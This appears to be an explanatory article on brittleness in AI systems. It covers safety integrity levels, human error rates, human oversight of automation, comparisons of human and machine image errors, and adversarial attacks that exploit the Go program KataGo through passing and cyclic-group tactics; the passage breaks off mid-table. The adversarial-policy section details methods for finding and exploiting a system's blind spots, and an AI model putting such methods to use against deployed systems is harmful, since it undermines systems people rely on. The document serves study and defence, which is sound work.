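# Brittleness in AI systems, and how human and machine failures differ

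## What brittleness means and how engineers measure failure

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it performs well under certain conditions and poorly outside them. People often fail at different times and for different reasons, so many organisations pair a person with a machine in the hope that each will make up for the other's failures.

A harmless failure occurred in October 2020, when the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match through an unmanned camera. Its software was designed to follow the light-coloured ball, but the camera kept panning to a linesman whose bald head was lit by the autumn sun. Viewers, some of whom had paid £10, missed the build-up to the visitors' goal, according to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. The manufacturer, Pixellot, admitted the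 problem in STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020) and promised a fix for the next game.

The *operating envelope* of such a camera is the range of conditions engineers designed and tested it for. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those used to train and test a system. The linesman was such an input if nobody at Pixellot had tried the camera on a shiny scalp in low sun. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a person or machine goes wrong, with its typical trigger and consequence. Here the trigger was a second pale, round object beside the pitch, and the consequence was that the camera filmed the linesman instead of the ball. A human camera operator will not mistake an official for the ball, but he has other failure modes, such as following a long pass too late or losing concentration in a dull second half.

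### From expert systems to learned ones

Complaints about brittleness date at least from the 1980s, when AI companies and laboratories were building expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow task, usually through if-then rules that engineers get from human experts. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two major limits on large software: the labour needed to build it and its brittleness on problems its builders had not foreseen. They proposed giving programs broad common-sense knowledge.

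The narrowness that made expert systems successful also made them brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that these programs focus on one task and that their stored knowledge often includes no statement of its limits. Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis and prescription, had rules that linked symptoms to diseases, but no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment works. It therefore could not reason from physiology about a puzzling patient, as a doctor can.

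Builders could extend the range of cases a system handled, but it took a lot of work. R1 configured customers' orders for VAX computers, and expanding it from about 750 rules to about 3,500 took more than 50 person-years. Roughly a third of the added rules extended it to new types of machine. Bobrow and colleagues reported that by 1986 it was configuring over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders.

Brittleness is harder to assess in learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) illustrates this with automatic brakes. In conventional software, a designer decides beforehand how the car will respond to its radar and speed, and reviewers can check the code against that decision. In a learned system, nobody makes that decision, and the response is determined only on the road, after testing is over. The builder of an expert system could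 read its rules to see where they ran out, but a trained network has no such list and will usually return an answer to any input. The standard test measures accuracy on examples held back from training. Developers almost always draw these at random from the same collection as the training examples, so the score measures performance only inside the envelope.

### Safety integrity levels

Industries that build aircraft, cars and chemical plants already have standard terms for how much failure they will accept. A *safety integrity level* (SIL) is a grade in engineering standards that sets a target limit on how often a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, an international standard that applies across industries, defines four levels. To choose one, analysts estimate the risk of a hazard without the safety function and compare it with the risk they can tolerate. The required level rises by roughly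 one for every factor of ten between the two.

The standard counts failures per demand for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. For functions that act more often or run continuously, it counts failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
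| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level covers a range, and writers quote different ends of it. Lohn gives the lenient end of SIL 4, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour and 10⁻⁴ per use. A reference sheet from the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs gives both limits for a SIL 4 function on low demand, whose failure probability is at least 10⁻⁵ and less than 10⁻⁴. Similarly, the figures 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour are the two ends of the same SIL 4 range.

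Aviation and the car industry have their own scales. In Lohn's approximate conversion, aviation grades run from one failure in a thousand hours for minor systems to one in a billion for the most critical. Automotive grades run from one in a million hours to one in a hundred million. Car engineers choose the grade by judging how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver can control it. An airbag that goes off by itself gets the strictest grade, and a failure of both rear lights gets the mildest. The driver's ability to control the situation matters a good deal for automation, because a component needs a lower grade when the driver can step in. As drivers do less, the same component has to meet a stricter grade.

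Lohn compared the AI of 2020 with these targets, using as his main example ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that programs must label. The best programs that year got the label right on their first guess in somewhat under 90 per cent of cases, and within five guesses in somewhat under 100 per cent. Even when allowed five guesses, they failed more than once in a hundred uses, which qualifies only for SIL 1, and with one guess they failed more than once in ten, which is too often for any level in the table.

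Continuous use is far more demanding. Take a camera that processes ten images a second, and ask for no more than one failure in a thousand hours, the least strict target on the aviation scale:

- 10 images × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 images an hour
- 36,000 × 1,000 hours = 36 million images for each permitted failure
- 1 ÷ 36,000,000 ≈ 0.00000003, so the accuracy has to be about 0.99999997

Even the least strict automotive grade is a thousand times stricter than that. The accuracy figures are from 2020, but higher accuracy does not quickly solve the problem. At ten classifications a second, a classifier that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still make 36 errors an hour.

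The calculation exaggerates the gap in one respect. It treats every wrong label as a failure and every image as an independent trial, while a car's camera takes ten nearly identical pictures of the same pedestrian each second. Missing her in one frame may do no harm if the network detects her in the next, but it may kill her if the network misses her in every frame because of something unusual in her appearance. SILs concern dangerous failures of a whole safety function, and a mislabelled picture is not by itself dangerous or a failure of the whole function. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as plain failure rates does the standards a disservice, and offers the numbers as a rough guide to the size of the gap. They are accurate enough for that purpose because the gap is several factors of ten.

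Each part of a system does not have to reach the target alone. The automotive standard lets engineers build a function of the strictest grade from two components of a middle grade, if the components are properly independent. Engineers can also restrict the system to certain places, such as dry and sunny ones, or give a person the chance to intervene.

### How sharp the edge is

Calling a system brittle implies that it works very well within its bounds. Lohn considers that too generous for the image and speech programs he examined, which were not reliable enough by the standards of critical systems even on exactly the kind of inputs they were trained to handle. He also disputes that performance collapses at the boundary. When he distorted photographs by increasing amounts, accuracy often fell gradually, though some distortions lowered it quickly.

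His figures for speech come from the developers of Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text program, who tested it against human listeners on several sets of recordings. On clearly read newspaper sentences, the program got 3.1 per cent of words wrong and people got 5.0 per cent. On real recordings with background noise, the program's error rate was 21.6 per cent and the human rate was 11.8 per cent. On Indian-accented English, the rates were nearly equal, at 22.9 per cent for the program and 22.2 per cent for people.

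Lohn interprets this as a gradual decline of about the same size as the human one, but the machine's error rate rose sevenfold between the newspaper sentences and the noisy recordings, while the human rate rose a little more than twofold. He also points out that the training data may have contained similar accents and noise, so some of these recordings may have been inside the envelope. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse, but they do not show that people and machines lose accuracy at the same rate. Lohn ran no human trial of his own on the distorted photographs, and he acknowledges that the photograph tests cannot settle the comparison. A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures, because the system's answer for any single photograph still changes from right to wrong at some point.

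A certifier needs to estimate how often unusual inputs will turn up and how badly the system will do on them. Lohn suggests sorting conditions into rough classes, from familiar to very far from the training data. The overall failure rate is then each class's frequency multiplied by its failure rate, summed over all the classes. For example, if 99 per cent of inputs are familiar and the system fails on one in a thousand of them, while the other 1 per cent are strange and it fails on 30 per cent of those, it will fail on about four inputs per thousand. Three quarters of those failures come from the strange inputs, and it is hard to estimate how common such inputs will be before the system has gone into use.

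### Putting a number on human error

Engineers had to deal with unreliable people long before unreliable AI, and they gave people failure rates too. *Human reliability analysis* assigns each task a *human error probability*, the chance that a person doing it will get it wrong. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reduces the techniques to two principles: any task has some probability of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that probability.

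HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J.C. Williams first proposed in 1985, turns these principles into a calculation. The analyst picks the closest of a few generic tasks, each with a basic error probability. A completely familiar, highly practised routine task has a value of 0.0004. Moving a system into a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, has 0.003. A totally unfamiliar task that somebody performs at speed has 0.55, worse than a coin toss. The analyst then lists the conditions that make errors likelier. Each has a maximum multiplier, *E*, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect, *A*, applies in the case at hand. The formula, in the form given in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, is:

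error probability = basic probability × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with a task and about 11 for time pressure. If time pressure applies at 40 per cent of its full effect to the procedure with a basic error probability of 0.003, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability rises to 0.015. If the operator is also somewhat unfamiliar with the task, at 25 per cent of full effect, the second multiplier is (17 − 1) × 0.25 + 1 = 5, and the probability rises to 0.075, or about one failure in thirteen attempts.

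Other multipliers are smaller. Boredom multiplies the chance of error by about 1.4, and people are about 2.4 times as likely to err at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Having one more person than the task requires multiplies the chance of error by about 1.2, though only three studies support that figure.

Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 with usable error data, and concluded that 32 of HEART's 38 original conditions needed no change. But Williams was checking his own method, and for some conditions they reached that conclusion because they found no new evidence. They are confident that the conditions matter but less sure by how much. HEART is therefore more reliable for judging which of two situations is riskier than for estimating the exact risk of either.

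Human failure rates have also been measured directly. In a report for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, plant operators taking requalification examinations on simulators are recorded as failing 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1 per cent. The report warns against applying this rate to real accidents.

### Why the standards fit AI badly

A failure rate of around one in a hundred is thus not unusual for a trained professional. Critical industries tolerate this rate because, according to Lohn, they have spent a century designing systems and certification procedures around fallible people. Comparable systems and procedures don't yet exist for an AI component with the same failure rate, and regulators could apply either of two sets of rules to it.

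Rules for software depend on reviewers being able to compare the code with a written description of what the program should do, but a learned system gives them little to compare. The rules also tend to avoid failure rates, although a measured error rate is the main evidence that developers of a learned system can provide. The American military's system-safety standard, for example, states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data".

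Rules for operators look more promising, since an AI that drives is doing a driver's job. Human drivers start on a permit, pass a written and a practical test, and can lose their licence later. Pilots and reactor operators must also log supervised hours. But an examiner who watches someone drive through a few streets relies on how much people have in common. The examiner assumes that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat will also stop for one in a chicken costume, and that assumption may not hold for a learned system.

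Human drivers differ from one another, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time, but no authority has the resources to test each of them in depth. Copies of one AI model are identical, so engineers can learn about all of them by testing one exhaustively. The copies also share any flaw, which exposes a fleet to *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several components, or several copies of a system, fail together. Lohn concludes that software rules are the better fit for now, because deep testing is possible and the shared risk makes it necessary.

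### The person as safeguard

If the machine cannot reach the target alone, engineers usually add a person. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can supervise it or step in while it runs. In the first two arrangements, the person is meant to be a *fail-safe*, which is a person or mechanism that limits the damage after a failure.

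In Scharre's analysis, the damage a failure can do depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. A weapon that needs approval for each shot can go wrong once before somebody stops it, while one that needs no approval could keep firing at the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A supervised system falls somewhere between, because the supervisor needs time to notice the problem and work out what to do. Some systems can detect an unfamiliar input and hand over control, but this helps only if someone is ready to take over, and nobody can do so in a car without a steering wheel.

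Scharre argues for keeping a person involved because people can adapt to circumstances that no programmer anticipated. The HEART figures complicate this argument. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway will probably steer round it, because driving is still a familiar job. But most people seldom practise taking over from a machine that has just failed, and they have to do it in a hurry. HEART assigns a multiplier of 17 to unfamiliarity and 11 to time pressure.

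People also behave differently when they work with a machine. *Automation bias* means that they follow its wrong advice, or miss a problem it did not flag, when they would have judged better alone. *Automation complacency* means that they monitor it less closely because it usually works. Both weaken human checking most on the tasks where people have learned to trust the machine.

Pairing a person with a machine aims for *complementarity*, which means the team performs better than either would alone. One method is *routing*, a rule that decides case by case whether the person or the machine gives the answer. Routing can't gain much if both go wrong on the same cases, so researchers measure *error consistency*, which is how far two decision-makers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Different errors are still not enough if the person notices the machine's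 mistake too late, such as after a car has hit something. Evaluating a pairing therefore means finding out whether people and machines fail differently enough and whether each can catch the other's failures in time.

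## Image classifiers and people: comparing their errors picture by picture

A person and a program that each label 80 out of 100 photographs correctly have the same accuracy, whether they mislabel the same 20 photographs or two completely different sets of 20. Always picking the correct label when either of them had it would get all 100 right only if the two sets of errors don't overlap.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared errors one picture at a time. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, then counted the share of pictures on which two observers agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Accurate observers agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that chance would produce. For two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and independent errors:

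expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Their measure of error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two observers err on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. For two observers who are both right 80 per cent of the time, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80 pictures out of 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For these two observers, different degrees of overlap have the following results per 100 pictures:

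| Overlap of errors | Kappa | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Chance level | 0 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| The worked example | 0.375 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Complete | 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The last column limits how many pictures any pairing can get right, because a routing rule can't supply a right answer that neither observer gave. At a kappa of 0.375, a perfect rule gets 90 pictures right, compared with 96 if the errors were independent.

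### Ten people and sixteen networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks scan a picture with small learned filters. The human answers came from earlier experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people labelled 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. Two people labelled ordinary photographs for comparison.

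The average kappa between two people on the cue-conflict images was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, an older network from 2012. Even CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of only 0.066 with people, but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

The networks' errors were more alike than people's were on all three sets of altered pictures. The most similar pair, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had a similarity score of 0.793 despite their different designs and depths (121 and 18 layers). A second network is therefore less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than their different designs would suggest.

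Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. The low kappa between them is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a large difference in accuracy also keeps kappa low. If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong cannot exceed 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. On the line drawings, average accuracy was about 0.87 for people and 0.23 for networks. Agreement between a typical person and a typical network could therefore be at most 0.36, and chance alone would produce 0.30, so kappa had to be below 0.1 whatever strategy the network used. The same calculation limits kappa to about 0.12 for the cue-conflict images, if the shape counts as the right answer.

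The silhouettes were a fairer test because people averaged about 75 per cent correct and the networks about 45 per cent, so kappa could reach about 0.4. On these pictures, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both right about 96 per cent of the time, the more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people, although that result rests on only two people.

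### Shortcut learning

The usual explanation for errors that people would not make is *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training pictures but fails elsewhere. Training rewards a network for right answers, whatever cue produces them. If nearly every boat in the collection is on water, the network can learn to use water as a cue for "boat" and may later mislabel a boat on a trailer. Testing on held-out pictures from the same collection will not reveal the problem, since nearly all of those boats are on water too.

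Cue-conflict images were designed to show which cue a network follows. People mostly named the shape and ImageNet-trained networks mostly named the texture, so many researchers concluded that the networks used texture as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues found that the choice of cue also affected how closely a network's errors matched people's. A network that followed shape about 21 per cent of the time had a kappa of roughly 0.07 with people, while one trained on pictures with altered textures followed shape 81 per cent of the time and reached 0.195. Part of that rise is arithmetical, because naming the shape more often also brings a network's accuracy closer to people's.

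Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in these images also included colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that many of the images show neither cue clearly and are hard for both people and machines.

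Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 50 photographs in each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- one with the texture smoothed away
- one in greyscale
- one cut into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape
- one cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which also breaks up the shapes of parts such as an ear or a wheel

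Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the pictures, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent after the coarse shuffle. After the fine shuffle it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The network therefore depended heavily on the shapes of small parts. The same design kept 62 per cent after the fine shuffle when trained with a more modern procedure, so much of the weakness came from the basic training. The percentages may depend on the choice of photographs, because the researchers mostly picked ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence.

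A network's confidence does not reliably fall when an image is unlike those it was trained on. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used automated search to produce images that looked like noise or abstract patterns to people but that networks assigned to familiar categories with over 99 per cent confidence. The search kept images that raised the network's score, whether or not they resembled an object. An ordinary classifier also has to divide its confidence among its labels even when none of them fits, whereas the people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment could press a "not clear" button. Such images are unlikely to turn up by accident, but they mean that a rule for routing images between machines and people cannot rely on the machine's confidence alone.

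### Distortions and a common scale

Snow, darkness and a shaking camera are more common problems than artificial noise patterns. Lohn's distortion tests covered such conditions, and accuracy often fell gradually. He altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them. The alterations included three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, and grey patches that hid part of the picture. All five networks did better with one large patch than with many small ones covering about the same area. Scattered small patches resemble falling snow, which a driver can usually see through.

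The networks tolerated different changes to the images. When Lohn changed the brightness, two versions of a design called VGG were comparatively steady, while Inception did badly, though it held up well against noise. ResNet-50 and Xception responded to brightness changes in much the same way despite their different designs. Networks that share many errors on line drawings can therefore still fail under different conditions, so an engineer has to test each one under the conditions it will meet.

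Lohn used weaker ranges for two kinds of noise because this noise was harder for the networks than for people. This makes the curves difficult to compare, since one step of blur has no natural equivalent in steps of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, addressed this by using human performance as the scale. They first transformed people's accuracies to spread out values near 0 and 1. Then, for each distortion at each strength, they calculated how far accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures and divided the fall by the normal spread in that level. On this scale, two distortions count as equally severe if they are equally hard for people, even if they look nothing alike.

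Xu and colleagues applied this scale to 65 conditions in an existing set of human answers, leaving out the most extreme ones, where people were only guessing. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads", where a distortion hides the real object and suggests a specific different one. Some of the same false leads also misled the models. Under severe distortion, people's errors became more individual. Only four people labelled the pictures in each condition, so the human baseline is rough.

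### Vision-language models

The networks of 2020 learned only from labelled photographs. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, usually in much larger numbers, and their errors are closer to human ones. Xu and colleagues compared two such models, CLIP and BLIP, with convolutional networks and with *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. The vision-language models were the most consistently human-like under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks were closer to people than transformers were under mild distortion, but their error consistency fell almost to zero under heavy blur and some heavy noise, where transformers did better. No model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors match each other's.

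The captions may have helped by teaching the models which objects people consider similar, as Xu and colleagues suggest. But the models also differed in the amount and variety of their training pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report kappa values for 17 sets of altered pictures. The average was 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a large model from OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. OpenCLIP was also more accurate on these pictures, at 78 per cent against 72 per cent for people. Its kappa was about two thirds of the human figure, whereas ResNet-50's 0.068 was about a fifth of the human figure for the images it was tested on. The two models' values are not directly comparable, because ResNet-50's came from cue-conflict images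 alone.

CLIP and BLIP are not chat models. There is less evidence about chat models, and it uses different measures. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models with people on six chart-reading tests by correlating their accuracy on each question. Every model's results predicted people's results far less well than other people's results did. For descriptions of everyday scenes, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that multimodal language models made fewer errors of every kind than older captioning programs. Their main remaining difference from people was that they sometimes based a description on different parts of the picture, so a correct description can rest on a cue that a person would not have used.

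### Brief viewing and better eyesight

The human errors in these comparisons come partly from the conditions of the test. In the experiments that Wolff and colleagues used, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a burst of visual noise meant to cut off further processing. The models received the whole picture in full detail. Someone who takes a blurred cat for a dog at a glance might correct the mistake on a second look. People also make systematic errors when they have plenty of time, as visual illusions show, so human vision is an imperfect standard.

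Wolff and colleagues tested whether the difference in input explains part of the gap. The eye and the early stages of vision filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly, so they blurred the pictures shown to OpenCLIP and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred versions. Kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which closed 60 per cent of the gap to the human figure. On cue-conflict images, the model chose shape over texture in 96 per cent of the relevant cases, up from 60 per cent without blurring and equal to the human rate.

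Blurring also cut the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the human average, and equal accuracies make a high kappa easier to reach. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Imagen, an image generator that researchers had used as a classifier, had a kappa of only 0.31 with almost the same accuracy, 71 per cent. Much of the apparent difference in how people and this model recognise objects thus seems to have come from how much detail each received.

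Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing. They note that people with more time make fewer errors, and that a larger share of the remaining errors come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand, which a model would not be expected to share. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave people longer, 2.5 seconds a picture. They also designed six new distortions, because blur and ordinary noise are now common in the web pictures used to train models, and a high score on those distortions may only reflect familiarity. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

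| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Overlaid picture fragments | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

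The best vision models roughly matched or beat the best people on most of these distortions. GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, beat the average person on four of the six. Yet kappa between vision models and people ranged from near zero to about 0.4, similar to the range for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Only one person labelled each picture, so their experiment provides no kappa between people with which to measure the remaining gap. On the pictures that Wolff and colleagues used, 0.4 would be close to the kappa between two people.

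The overlaid fragments also suggest that models still take shortcuts. At full strength the fragments hid about 92 per cent of the object, but some models named it correctly, probably from what was left of the background. Using the background works in this test because the objects are in their usual surroundings, but it could mislead a model when an object appears somewhere unusual. Li and colleagues did not test the models on swapped backgrounds, so their explanation is likely but untested.

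As models improve, kappa becomes less informative about how they work. A model that is nearly always right agrees with a person on almost exactly the pictures that the person gets right. Chance predicts the same agreement, so kappa approaches zero. On the checkerboard pictures, the best model was right 98.6 per cent of the time, which left few errors for a person to correct, whatever the kappa. Pairing a person with a model could help more on the mosaics, because the average person and the best model were each right only about half the time. If their kappa were 0.4, at least one of them would be right on about 67 pictures in 100, compared with 51 for the person alone and 54 for the model alone. A routing rule would reach 67 only if it picked the right one whenever only one of them was right.

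## Go and chess programs: exploitable errors and the value of a human partner

In a board game, an opponent can look for the positions a program handles worst and steer play towards them, whereas a distorted photograph tests a program on whatever the distortion happens to produce. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

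In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how play might continue. The search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 visits a move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

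### Training an opponent against one program

The opponent, or *adversary*, began as a random network. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run any position through that network but did not use its weights. A random player would lose every game to a strong one and learn little, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

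A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. At that point, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary then lost every game. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it learned to exploit a different weakness.

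### The cyclic group

The second adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost by ordinary standards. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a ring, which Go researchers call a *cyclic group*. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. He judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

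David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the error comes from counting the same liberties more than once. Information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone, so in a ring it can return to its starting point. Unless the network detects the repetition, it will count those liberties again and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single stone could break a ring and dramatically alter KataGo's evaluation, although the real state of the game hardly changed. This shows that the ring shape causes the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

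Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo trained on few of them. It also trained against a copy of itself, which presumably overrated rings too and seldom attacked them.

The table gives the share of games the second adversary won with and without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits a move.

| KataGo's search per move | KataGo with the passing rule | KataGo without it |
|---|---|---|
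| None | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

The last two figures come from few games and could each be ten points off. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, because a search that looks far enough ahead will reach the capture, but the adversary learned to play the decisive move earlier. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, that move came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against KataGo with much less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five.

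### A person who copied the method

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its method himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. He beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits a move, and he also beat another program, Leela Zero.

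The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was handicapped in those games because it predicted people's replies as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have changed the results much.

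Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. People have since used cyclic attacks by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs share the weakness even though separate teams built them, which makes it a common-cause failure. A second Go program checking KataGo's moves would give little protection if both programs overrate the same ring of stones.

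### Three attempted repairs

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training the program on the positions it got wrong. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from cyclic positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits.

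Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo, and tried two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new cyclic attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The developers then added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but another attack, which built a larger, oblong ring, won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version.

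They also found an attack that did not use a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbade the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule prohibited. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it won less often as KataGo searched more.

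The second repair was an arms race over nine rounds, in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final program nearly always beat the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary used a ring with a smaller group inside. The variants look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to stop. Training did make some attacks harder. One that had not been part of the arms race won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

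For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. The new program, trained from scratch, played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. It still misjudged rings. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

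| Repair | Original attack's win rate | New attack's win rate at 65,536 visits | New attack's training cost, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions added to training | 0% | 56% | 9% |
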